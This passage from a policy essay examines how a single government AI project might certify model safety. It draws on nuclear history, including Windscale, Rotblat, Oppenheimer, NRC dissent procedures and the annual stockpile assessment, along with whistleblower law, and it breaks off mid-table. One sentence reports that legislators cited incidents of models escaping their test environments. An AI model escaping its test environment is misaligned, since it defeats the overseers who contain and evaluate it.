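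Windscale partly fits the reputational model. Congress was like an employer deciding whether to take Britain on as a partner, and the report contained private information about Britain's competence. But Macmillan was protecting the country's standing more than his own record as a manager, and he didn't continue a bad project, since neither reactor ever ran again. Windscale is therefore better evidence that leaders hide embarrassing findings than that they certify unsafe systems. In an AI project, hiding findings could lead to unsafe certification, because a signer who never sees an honest account of the last accident may let it happen again.

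### When pride makes people careful

Commitment to a mission can also lead people to insist on safety. The physicist John Cockcroft, who believed in atomic energy and ran Britain's atomic research establishment, demanded that filters be added to the tops of Windscale's tall chimneys during construction. The filters were expensive and awkward to fit, and people called them "Cockcroft's Folly". In 1957 they caught much of the radioactive dust from a fire at the site.

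People who want a technology to last for decades have good reason to fear an early disaster. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge and a lifelong advocate of nuclear power, told his scientists that Schlesinger wanted them to testify without reservation. In a letter to Schlesinger, he also criticised the AEC for leaving the laboratories out when it wrote the interim rules, and said he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments.

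Even Shaw was strict in some ways, insisting that the reactor for the Idaho cooling tests meet rigorous quality standards. The contractor objected that this made little sense for a reactor that would be put through a deliberate accident. Walker lists the standards among the causes of the project's delays. Shaw's pride in good engineering helped delay the experiment that could have settled the cooling dispute.

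Leaders can also stake their reputations on stopping, as the FDA's Peter Marks did when he promised to resign if the agency approved an unproven Covid vaccine. After such a promise, a leader would lose face by signing off. It also helps if superiors understand that even good managers can't foresee every flaw. In the example above, suppose talented managers identify the right project only 50% of the time and others 40%. Switching then lowers a manager's reputation from 52% to 45%, which she accepts to gain 20 units. AI may be a field where even talented managers often misjudge, since nobody can reliably predict how a new model will behave. A minister who treats every failed model as proof of bad management would give the director a reason to hide the next one.

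### Telling the two effects apart

A project that wanted to know which pressure was affecting its judgments could change one condition at a time:

| Change | If mission identity is the cause | If reputation is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The director gives a risk estimate that nobody can trace to her | It stays low | It is higher than her public estimate |
| Another long-serving insider replaces her | Judgments stay lenient | The new director admits inherited flaws sooner |
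| Test results go to the minister at the same time as the director | Staff still read them favourably | The director stops bad models more readily |
| Reviewers assess test records without knowing whose model produced them | They find more faults in the project's own model | Little changes, since the reviewers have no public record to defend |

The last comparison is the most practical, because a project has only one director but may have thousands of test records. The project could give reviewers the same records with different labels, some naming its own model and others a foreign one. If reviewers flagged 20% of the supposedly foreign records as dangerous and 10% of those labelled as their own, about 200 records under each label would make chance an unlikely explanation. The test would work only if reviewers couldn't recognise their own model's style, which might be hard to ensure.

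The results could still mislead, because a director who privately reports a higher risk may be hiding it from the public out of fear of a foreign rival rather than concern for her reputation. It would help to ask her whether she would still sign if the rival had stopped work. If she would refuse, security urgency probably explains more of her decision than her reputation does. Asking her for a second risk estimate under the same assumption would not settle this, since her belief about the model's flaws should be the same either way.

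## What can a dissenting safety researcher do when there is one employer?

A biased director does less damage if her staff can contradict her. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) describes how people respond when an organisation goes wrong, either by leaving ("exit") or by staying and objecting ("voice"). A safety researcher at an AI company can do either, because other companies want her skills. If there were only one project, she could still resign, but no other employer in the country would have comparable models for her to work on.

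### Would more people object, or fewer?

Hirschman's theory supports two opposite predictions. He got the idea from Nigeria's railways, which performed badly while their angriest freight customers switched to private truckers instead of pressing for reform (Lowenstein 2025). AI companies may lose their best critics to one another in the same way. strategy+business' *Exit strategies* concludes that less competition can sometimes improve an organisation, because people who can't easily leave have more reason to fix it.

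But managers also listen to critics because the critics might leave. Suppose a researcher asks for a month's delay, which would be a loss of 10 units for the director. If the director refuses, there is a 40% chance that the researcher joins a competitor, which would be a loss of 30 units for the project. Refusing therefore leads to an average loss of 12 units, so the director agrees. If there is no competitor to join, the chance of losing the researcher might fall to 10%. The average loss from refusing is then only 3 units, so the director refuses.

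With these invented numbers, four researchers in a single project would have to object together to have as much influence as one has in a company. The merger might produce those extra objectors, since people who would have left are still there. But objecting also becomes riskier. If it carries a 5% chance of dismissal, a researcher who could find similar work within three months risks less than a week's pay on average. If dismissal would end her career in the field and cost her five years' pay, she risks three months' pay. The optimistic prediction therefore depends on people being able to object safely.

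Some people will object whatever the consequences for them. In a later article, also called *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that he had underrated voice by treating it only as a burden, when speaking up sometimes benefits the speaker. But if a project relies on people's willingness to object regardless of the consequences, only its bravest staff will do so.

### What leaving achieves today

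A researcher who leaves an AI company can take her skills to a company she trusts more. Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff who were worried about safety left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Within two weeks he joined Anthropic to do similar work.

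Moving to a competitor keeps safety research going when one employer neglects it, but it can also strengthen that competitor in the race. Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, from which he resigned on 8 September 2026. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he accused Anthropic of being "locked in a race to get there first". He did not announce a move to a third developer.

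Coxon's resignation was mainly a warning to outsiders. He had first meant only to leave, but then decided that the resignation itself could be useful. Levine points out in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* that managers can count the people who leave without learning why they left. Coxon gave his reasons in public, and tens of millions of people saw them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to a follow-up post by Hubinger, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. In that post, he said Anthropic considers the danger from present models small.

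The warning had some political effect. The following week, ten members of the House of Representatives asked their leaders to bring forward AI safety legislation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They mostly cited recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, so Coxon's resignation was at most one cause. The House was about to recess until after the midterm elections, and President Trump had just called fears about AI a "hoax".

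Staff can also bargain by threatening to leave. The clearest example at an AI company had little to do with safety research. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board was the body that could restrain the company, and the staff defeated it because they had somewhere else to go. In a single project, cautious researchers would lose this bargaining power, but so would colleagues who wanted to overrule a cautious board.

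Competition between employers also makes collective objections easier. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to regulate the technology and slow it down, according to Scripps News. By signing with people from other companies, employees can ask for a rule that applies to everyone, so that their own company doesn't fall behind by slowing down alone. Staff of a single project wouldn't need allies at other domestic companies, but they would all depend on the employer they were criticising.

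### How exit removes critics

An organisation may become less careful when its critics leave. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers are unusually worried about safety. Each year a quarter of them leave, compared with 5% of the others, and the company hires nobody. After four years the worried group has shrunk from 20% of the researchers to about 9%. If the company picks five researchers at random to review a model, the chance that at least one comes from the worried group falls from about 67% to 37%.

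Some managers would welcome the departure of their critics. Levine observes that bureaucrats often like to see their most troublesome clients go because it makes their work easier. Lowenstein gives the harsher example of Cuba, which has tolerated some emigration to weaken the potential for unrest. A single project would keep more of its critics, if it hired them in the first place. But a state that merges several companies can choose whom to take, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens who might not get a security clearance. Others would refuse to work on a military project. The project's staff could therefore be less critical than the staff of the companies it replaced, even if nobody left.

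### What a classified project takes away

A researcher who resigned from a classified single project could still work at a university or an ordinary software company, but not on the most capable models. Taking her skills abroad might look like treason.

She would also lose the freedom to publish. People with access to the most secret American programmes sign agreements that require them to submit their writing for government review, usually for the rest of their lives. The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement in 1980 against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without permission. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no secrets, but the Court still let it take his earnings from it. Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information. But in an AI project, the test results that made a researcher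 resign would probably be classified, so she could say she was worried but not give the evidence.

Companies have also tried to buy silence. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A government is less likely to back down over classified information, and a researcher who reveals it can go to prison.

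Her employer could also end her career by withdrawing her clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for denying a clearance to a labourer at a submarine base, who lost his job as a result. Although the case did not involve whistleblowing, it makes clearance decisions hard to challenge. A 2012 presidential directive and a 2014 statute forbid agencies to use clearances to punish protected whistleblowing. An employee can appeal to a panel of three inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy to the head of the agency, who makes the decision.

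### Which whistleblower laws would apply?

Moving researchers from companies into the government could improve their legal protection. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when government employees make them. Protections for private employees mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous model may be legal. California's AI law protects some warnings about legal conduct, but only if the risk is catastrophic. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

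A dissenting researcher's legal protection would depend largely on where the government put the project. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most civil servants, including those in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. It excludes the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies, whose staff have separate, weaker protections. Neither set of protections covers someone who gives classified information to a newspaper. In a licensed monopoly, researchers would still be private employees.

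Even the stronger law might protect safety testers less than other whistleblowers. According to a press release from Senator Chuck Grassley, carried by Capitol Releases, federal employees who report problems as part of their normal duties must meet a higher standard of proof than other whistleblowers when they claim retaliation. Reporting problems is a safety tester's job, so that standard could apply to most of her reports. Grassley and Senator Ron Wyden have introduced a bill to remove the difference.

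Retaliation is hard to prove in any case. Sayidali and colleagues mention that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect current and former employees of AI companies, and independent contractors, who reasonably believe they are reporting a serious danger or security weakness. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass his original bill by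 unanimous consent in late September and that it was still pending on 5 November. Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress takes office in January has to start again.

Grassley's bill may not help much in a single project, even if it passes. Its sponsors wrote it for companies, so it would fit a licensed monopoly better than a government agency. And even with a ban on retaliation, a dismissed researcher would have no other employer to go to.

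### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, asked permission to leave the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning from James Chadwick, the head of the British team, that there would be no German bomb. He gave this account in a 1985 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

When Chadwick passed on the request, American security officers produced a file with allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Poland and give the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Rotblat showed that much of the file was false, and the officers let him go on condition that he did not discuss his reasons with his colleagues. He told them he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He left on Christmas Eve 1944, and a box of his papers disappeared on the journey home.

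Rotblat's exit had almost no influence on the project. The public did not know the project existed, and his colleagues did not know why he was leaving, so he could not warn either group. He also had no safer bomb project to join. He no longer had to be complicit, which Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* lists as the first benefit of leaving. According to Rotblat, some colleagues agreed that the work should stop once Germany was no longer a threat, but stayed because they feared for their careers.

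Rotblat objected to the bomb's purpose rather than its safety, and he was leaving a secret wartime project. He could return to his university in Liverpool, and he later built a distinguished career in medical physics. Leaving might be harder for an AI researcher whose work requires the largest models.

Scientists who stayed and objected had little more success. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They sent it through official channels, as the security rules required, whereas Coxon's post needed nobody's approval to reach the public. General Groves held the petition back until the end of the month, and Truman apparently never saw it.

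### Robert Oppenheimer loses his clearance

In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds and partly because the available design looked unlikely to work. Truman ordered the programme anyway. In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and its charges included his opposition to the bomb.

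A three-member panel heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lead lawyer had no clearance and could not see much of the evidence. The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, calling his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing". The commissioners then ruled against him by four to one, one day before his consulting contract would have expired. They said they had relied on his character and associations, not on his advice about the bomb.

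The AEC did have other grounds. Oppenheimer had many communist friends in the 1930s, and he admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the AEC had known most of this in 1947, when it confirmed his clearance. Since then he had given unwelcome advice and made powerful enemies. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled the 1954 decision, citing an unfair process.

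Oppenheimer's security hearing shows how an employer can remove a critic without refuting his criticism. The panel did not have to decide whether the crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb had been a good idea. Almost anyone with a long career has something in a security file that officials can reconsider later. After losing his clearance, Oppenheimer could still do theoretical physics as director of a research institute in Princeton, but an AI tester who lost access to the models could no longer test them.

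Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly, so he left in 1951 and campaigned for a second weapons laboratory, which the government opened at Livermore, California, the following year. A single AI project could keep two laboratories so that dissenters could move between them. But this would not protect a researcher who lost her security clearance, because both laboratories would require one.

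### A formal way to disagree

An organisation can also promise to hear objections. The NRC, the AEC's successor as reactor regulator, has one of the best-developed procedures. An employee who disagrees with an official position can file a "differing professional opinion":

1. She normally raises the problem with her supervisor first. If that fails, she describes in writing the agency's position, her own view and what might happen if the agency ignores it.
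2. A programme manager checks that the objection qualifies.
3. A senior manager appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the disputed decision. The employee can suggest names for one of the seats.
4. The panel investigates and reports to the senior manager, who makes a decision.
5. The employee can appeal to a higher official, and can ask the agency to publish the file at the end.

A separate procedure lets staff refuse to endorse a document before the NRC issues it. Their objection goes on record, and managers must answer it but can still issue the document.

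In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lead inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a dissenting opinion about newly studied earthquake faults nearby. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that it could withstand earthquakes on those faults, as its licence required. The review panel and the official who decided his appeal both disagreed, and the plant ran throughout the review. The reviewers may have been right about the earthquake risk. But because his objection did not stop the plant, the burden of proof in effect fell on Peck instead of the owner.

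Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, had more success but waited much longer for it. In 1991 he began warning that cracked tubes in steam generators could fail during an accident. An outside advisory committee reviewed the dispute and reported in 2001 that several of his concerns deserved further work, although it accepted the NRC's general approach to repairing the tubes.

The NRC forbids retaliation against people who use these procedures, but in a 2018 internal study some staff said that raising concerns had harmed their careers. These accounts are hard to check because a manager can honestly think that someone who objects often is also bad at the job.

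Secrecy makes dissent riskier. In 2012 Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote to its chairman that a dam failure could flood the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina, and sent copies to members of Congress. The NRC had withheld much of this information on security grounds. Its inspector general investigated Criscione for releasing the information and referred the case to prosecutors, who declined to charge him. He was a civil servant writing to elected officials about an unclassified document. A researcher who did the same in a secret AI project would take a much larger risk.

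### What an AI project would need to change

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent channel for the technical staff of a government AI project. She wants it to resolve disputes, unlike the US State Department's Dissent Channel, which promises diplomats a reply but no ruling. A surrogate would argue the case so that the researcher could stay anonymous. This might work for a flaw that fifty people could have noticed, but if only three people ran the test, the director could easily guess who had objected.

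The channel would also have to be fast, because a process that takes months is useless if the project plans to approve a model next week. As a precedent for emergency warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to urgent threats. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took from nine and a half hours to less than one. But CRITIC carries intelligence that leaders want to receive, and they might not respond to a warning about the project's own model even if it arrived just as quickly.

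A stronger rule would automatically pause the approval after each objection, for example for two weeks. In the invented example from the second section, a month's delay does the public one unit of harm and a missed flaw does 1,000. A two-week pause then does half a unit of harm, so it is worthwhile if more than one objection in 2,000 prevents such a flaw from being missed. If a month's delay also adds five units of expected harm from a foreign rival, the pause does three units, and about one objection in 330 has to succeed. The rule could therefore be worth having even if nearly all the objections were wrong.

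Staff might abuse such a rule by filing one objection after another, so the project could limit each person to one automatic pause a year. It would also have to decide who rules on the objection when the two weeks end. If the panel's members depend on the director for their next jobs, they have nearly as much to lose as the researcher who objected. Proposals for outside boards and auditors try to solve the same problem.

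## How are nuclear weapons certified without explosive testing?

Every year the United States government reviews whether its nuclear weapons are still safe and reliable, and since 1992 it has done so without exploding any of them. This review, called the annual assessment, is probably the closest working parallel to a safety declaration inside a single AI project, because the weapons laboratories have no commercial competitors and the people who sign the assessment have to rely on indirect evidence.

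### What replaced the explosions

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in Nevada on 23 September 1992. It had carried out 1,030 tests by its own count, beginning with Trinity, and a test could settle many disputes about whether a design worked. A voluntary moratorium then ended testing, and the next year the government set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses experiments and computer models to assess the weapons instead.

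*Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes how the yearly review began. In 1995 President Clinton wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, so he ordered an annual report on whether the weapons still worked. He would be prepared to leave the treaty if the secretaries of energy and defence told him that a test was critical. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the moratorium on testing continued, and in 2002 Congress wrote the review into law.

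Officials at the laboratories distinguish this yearly assessment from certification. A laboratory certifies a warhead once, when it shows that the design meets the military's requirements, and the certificate lasts until someone withdraws it or the warhead is retired. The yearly assessment covers only whether the warhead still meets its original standard.

The laboratories try to change the weapons as little as possible so that they can certify them without explosive testing. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), modifying some components would require a nuclear test, so engineers rebuild those parts as closely as they can to the original specifications.

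### The yearly cycle

GAO followed the 2005 review, which took about 14 months. The main steps were these, with the deadlines now in force:

1. Staff pick weapons at random, take them apart and test the pieces in a laboratory or on the flight of a mock weapon. Any serious problem leads to a formal investigation.
2. Scientists run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They also simulate explosions on supercomputers and check the programs against records of the old tests.
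3. The responsible laboratories write a technical report on each type of weapon. It goes through three to five drafts, which the other laboratories also read.
4. A "red team" at each laboratory challenges the findings.
5. By 1 December, four people each send in their own judgment: the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, and the head of Strategic Command, the military command that would use the weapons.
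6. The secretaries of energy and defence pass these reports to the president by 1 February, and he sends them to Congress by 15 March.

Random sampling finds common defects much more reliably than rare ones. The laboratories traditionally took apart about 11 weapons of each type a year. A sample of 22 over two years has a 90% chance of including at least one defective weapon if a tenth of the weapons have the defect, but only a 20% chance if one in a hundred does.

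The head of Strategic Command gets separate advice from a group made up mostly of retired weapons experts, who question everyone involved at a week-long conference each June. He might have to use the weapons, so he has a strong reason to want to hear about duds. A single AI project might have no equivalent if the officials who wanted to use its models were also pressing for early approval.

### May anyone alter the letters?

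Nobody may alter the four reports, often called letters, on their way to the president. Congress moved this rule from section 2525 of title 50 of the US Code to title 10 in December 2025. The current version, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, requires the two secretaries to forward "each report, without change". They can add comments and their own conclusions, and so can the president. If the president fails to send the reports to Congress on time, the directors and the head of Strategic Command must brief the defence committees by 30 March.

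The law also requires each signer to state whether a nuclear test is necessary and, if so, which test would resolve the problem and why nothing else would. Signers must also list any tests that would be useful but not essential, and describe anything that makes the weapons harder to judge. A director who has doubts therefore can't legally stay silent about testing.

A related provision of the U.S. Code, *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability*, protects the laboratory directors. As it stood before the 2025 move, it barred anyone from punishing or constraining a director for giving the president or Congress a professional view of the stockpile. Until 2013, it barred only the president's representatives from doing so.

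These rules have two gaps. They protect a letter after its author has submitted it, but someone could still pressure a director while he is drafting it. The directors work for contractors that run the laboratories for the government, so the government can influence their careers without mentioning a letter. The reports are also classified, so the public has to rely on officials' summaries and can't check whether a positive summary leaves out concerns raised in the report.

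### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 the laboratories began developing a common method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. They find each point at which a weapon could fail, then compare the room for error with how large the error might be.

The JASON report *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) explains the idea with a petrol engine. JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the government. Once a spark is strong enough to ignite the fuel, making it stronger hardly changes the energy released, but a spark that is slightly too weak releases almost none. Engineers therefore need to know how far the spark is above the ignition threshold, which JASON calls a "cliff".

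A modern nuclear weapon has a similar threshold. Its first stage, the primary, must release enough energy to set off the second. Suppose the laboratory's best estimates are that the primary will release at least 60 units of energy and that the second stage needs 40. The margin, *M*, is 20. The first estimate might be as much as 5 units too high and the second as much as 3 too low, so the uncertainty, *U*, is 8. The ratio *M*/*U* is 2.5. Even if both errors were that large, the primary would release at least 55 units, more than the 43 the second stage would need.

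Now suppose the weapon gets older than any the laboratory has studied, and the staff become twice as unsure of both figures. *U* rises to 16 and the ratio falls to 1.25, although nobody has measured any change in the weapon. In the worst case, the primary would now release 50 units when the second stage needed 46. The laboratory could raise the ratio by studying old plutonium to reduce the uncertainty, or by replacing a part to increase the margin. According to the National Academies' 2009 review *Use of the QMU Methodology*, designers can track the ratio as the gas in a weapon ages to decide when to replace its container.

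A ratio well above 1 is supposed to give confidence, but how much confidence depends on what *U* means. The National Academies found that the laboratories had no agreed rule on whether it stood for one standard deviation (a measure of typical error) or two. If the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the difference is enormous:

| Ratio | Chance of failure if *U* is one standard deviation | Chance of failure if *U* is two |
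|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 1.25 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 160 |

The laboratories usually treated *U* as an outer limit on the error. If that limit were correct, a weapon with any ratio above 1 could not fail. They wanted ratios well above 1 because their estimate of the limit could itself be wrong. JASON defined the margin differently, subtracting *U* before dividing, so the weapon in the example would have a ratio of 1.5 when new and 0.25 when old. A reader who doesn't know which definition a report used could easily misread its ratios.

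### Where judgment enters

The National Academies called the method sound and valuable, but concluded that it would depend on expert judgment for the foreseeable future. People have to decide which points of failure to include and how wrong the computer models might be. The list of failure points was incomplete in 2009. Some of the physics was missing from the models or present only in crude form. Scientists covered the largest gap with four adjustable numbers, or "knobs", set so that the simulations matched old tests.

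A simulation can match past explosions and still be wrong about a weapon that has aged or changed. The National Academies found no clear way to measure how similar a new case is to the ones already tested, so an experienced designer has to judge. Fewer such designers remain each year, because nobody has been able to learn the job through nuclear tests since 1992.

Two batches of weapons can also have the same average reliability but different risks of complete failure. The National Academies compared a batch in which 90% of the weapons will work with one that has a 90% chance that all will work and a 10% chance that none will. Using two weapons from the first batch raises the chance that at least one works to 99%, but with the second batch the chance stays at 90% however many are used. Copies of an AI model are more like the second batch, because a flaw in the model is in every copy.

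The experts themselves may be unreliable, and JASON suggested measuring this. After informal talks at the laboratories, its members guessed that about 24 of nearly 1,200 nuclear tests, or about 2%, had seriously surprised the people who planned them. (The total is higher than 1,030 probably because some tests involved several explosions.) The figure is rough because they had not gone through the records, and they recommended that an outside historian do so. It may also be too high for modern weapons, which the laboratories have studied more closely. Congress can still use it to judge the experts' confidence without understanding the physics. JASON contrasted it with NASA's claim, made before two space shuttles were lost, that the chance of a fatal shuttle crash was one in 100,000.

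JASON was less satisfied with the state of the method, calling it "highly promising" but unfinished. It found that people at the laboratories disagreed about what the method was. Some managers saw it as a way to set priorities, while some younger designers feared an endless search for precise answers to badly framed questions. By then the laboratories had been submitting favourable assessments for almost a decade. Those assessments also rested on other evidence, but the laboratories had expressed at least some of their confidence before there was an agreed way to measure it.

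### Rival laboratories as reviewers

Los Alamos and Livermore both design the nuclear parts of warheads and have competed for this work since Livermore opened in 1952. When GAO wrote its 2007 report, they were competing to design a replacement warhead. Each laboratory therefore has people who understand the other's weapons and have little reason to judge them leniently. Sandia, the third laboratory, engineers the non-nuclear parts.

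The law requires each laboratory director to set up a red team with experts from the other two laboratories. GAO found that team members could interview employees without telling management first, and that some members were retired, which people thought made them more independent. But the teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments or gather data. They could only ask questions and make recommendations to the director. At Los Alamos, only the director and senior weapons managers saw the results, while Livermore and Sandia shared them more widely with staff.

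Current law requires red teams. It also allows a stronger check, but does not require it. The government may set up "dual validation teams" from the design laboratory that is not in charge of a warhead. These teams have access to all the inspection and test data and do their own calculations and experiments. They could find an error that a red team would miss because it had only the figures from the laboratory in charge.

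Rivalry doesn't make the reviewers fully independent. Los Alamos and Livermore rely on the same agency for money, use many of the same methods and learned from the same tests. The University of California has long helped to manage both. If their designers share a mistaken assumption about how plutonium ages, each laboratory may confirm the other's mistake. Both laboratories would probably also suffer if Congress lost faith in the whole stewardship programme.

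The summary sent to the president in March 2006 recorded that the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether their scientific tools were good enough. It also recorded that the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command disagreed about the long-term need for nuclear tests.

### When earlier assurances were wrong

The W47, a Livermore warhead for the navy's Polaris missiles, shows how a repair can fail when nobody can test it fully. Just before the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, a safety test suggested that an accident might set off a small nuclear explosion. The designers couldn't test a new design, so they put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the warhead's core. A motor would pull the wire out when the weapon was armed.

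The wire corroded and became brittle. If it broke, part of it would stay in the core and the warhead would be a dud. Later accounts suggest that between half and three quarters of the warheads might have failed, and the laboratory had to rebuild them. In May 1962 a submarine had fired a Polaris missile with a live W47, which exploded as planned, but that test could not show what a few more years of corrosion would do.

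The second case dates from 1990, when the country was still testing. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review the safety of the nuclear arsenal. The safety standard was that if a weapon's ordinary explosive went off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT must be below one in a million. The panel reported that, for some warheads, new three-dimensional computer calculations had shown a greater danger of accidental nuclear explosion than experts had believed.

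Simulation helped to uncover a mistake that decades of test explosions had not revealed. The tests hadn't covered every way an accident might set off the explosive, and the older calculations had been too simple. This partly supports the present system, which puts most of its effort into simulation. But the W47 suggests that simulation is less trustworthy when engineers have changed something that no past test covers.

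Drell's panel also criticised the W88, a newer warhead for submarine missiles. Its explosive was easier to set off by accident than the alternatives, and the warhead sat close to rocket fuel that could also detonate. The navy kept the design and still uses it. The W88 can pass every annual assessment by still meeting its original standard, so a favourable letter doesn't mean that a weapon is as safe as designers could make it.

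### Has any letter asked for a test?

As far as the public record shows, no laboratory director or head of Strategic Command has ever said in an annual assessment that the country must resume nuclear testing. The Congressional Research Service counted 11 years of favourable results by 2007. In May 2026 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, told senators that the laboratory leaders and the head of Strategic Command had "again certified" the weapons, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. *Wright* (Salem, 2026), an article in the American trade press, confirms that the secretary saw no need for explosive tests.

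The absence of a request for a test in the annual letters is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials told GAO that they would report an urgent need at once rather than wait for the letters. They also said they would try everything else first, including replacing parts, retiring some weapons and granting exceptions to the military's requirements. An exception may be sensible, but it lowers the standard a weapon has to meet, much as the Trinity doctors raised their limit for radiation.

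Supporters of the system can argue that the letters are favourable because the weapons are sound. Inspections find faults, engineers fix them, and scientists understand the explosions better than they did in 1992. The letters also contain bad news on other subjects. GAO reports that the technical assessments drew attention to inspection backlogs and to problems at the plant in Texas that takes weapons apart. A director eager to please would presumably have left those out. However, such bad news can bring a laboratory more money, and the government even has to warn the laboratories not to use the technical reports to lobby for new facilities.

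A sceptic would reply that a call for testing is different because it would start an international crisis and suggest that the stewardship programme, which pays for much of the laboratories' work, had failed. Each favourable letter also makes it harder for later directors to object, since they would have to explain what their predecessors had missed.

The length of the record can't show whether directors saw no need for a test or were afraid to ask for one, because nobody outside the system knows how often a real need arises. If one arises in 2% of years, honest directors would have a 55% chance of going 30 years without asking for a test, while directors who would never dare to ask would be certain to. Someone who began with even odds between the two explanations should then put the probability of timidity at only about 65%. If a real need arises in 10% of years, honest directors would have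 only a 4% chance of such a record, and it would look very suspicious.

### The president's order

Since October 2025, the pressure has instead been toward testing. Minutes before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump posted a message that seemed to order new nuclear tests (Fortune, 2025). He wanted them "on an equal basis" with other countries (Arms Control Association, 2025). When reporters asked whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, he would not say.

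Wright tried to clarify a few days later, speaking of "system tests" and "noncritical explosions", which check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear blast, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. In December the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) still found it unclear what would change. Thomas DiNanno, the official in charge of arms control, told senators in March that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026), a Reuters report. He accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, which both deny, and called America's restraint an "intolerable disadvantage".

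None of these officials claimed that the weapons were unsafe or unreliable. Wright told the Senate in May that the president might want a test for "other reasons". Brandon Williams, who runs the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, agreed that the decision was political as well as technical and belonged to the president. In January he had said it was "certainly not my job to agree" with Trump about testing (Salem, 2026, *NNSA’s Williams*).

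This is close to the first section's recommendation to separate finding out how large a risk is from deciding what to do about it. The president can order a test for diplomatic reasons without anyone pretending that the warheads need it. The arrangement would fail if the president's wish for a test led a director to conclude that one was needed. Directors could easily give in to such pressure in the annual letter, because they must also list tests that "might have value", which could describe almost any test.

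A test could also have harmful effects that no letter covers. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow with their own tests and catch up, because the United States already has so much more test data than they do. On 30 September, NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada that used only chemical explosives and was meant to make small nuclear tests easier to detect (NNSA, 2026).

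The technical argument for explosive testing may grow stronger if the laboratories build new warhead designs, because data from past tests are less useful for judging a design the more it differs from those the country has tested. The Congressional Research Service mentions analysts who fear that new designs could lead to demands for explosive tests.

### How far this carries over to AI

An AI project would have better evidence than the weapons laboratories in one respect and worse evidence in most others:

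| | Nuclear weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|
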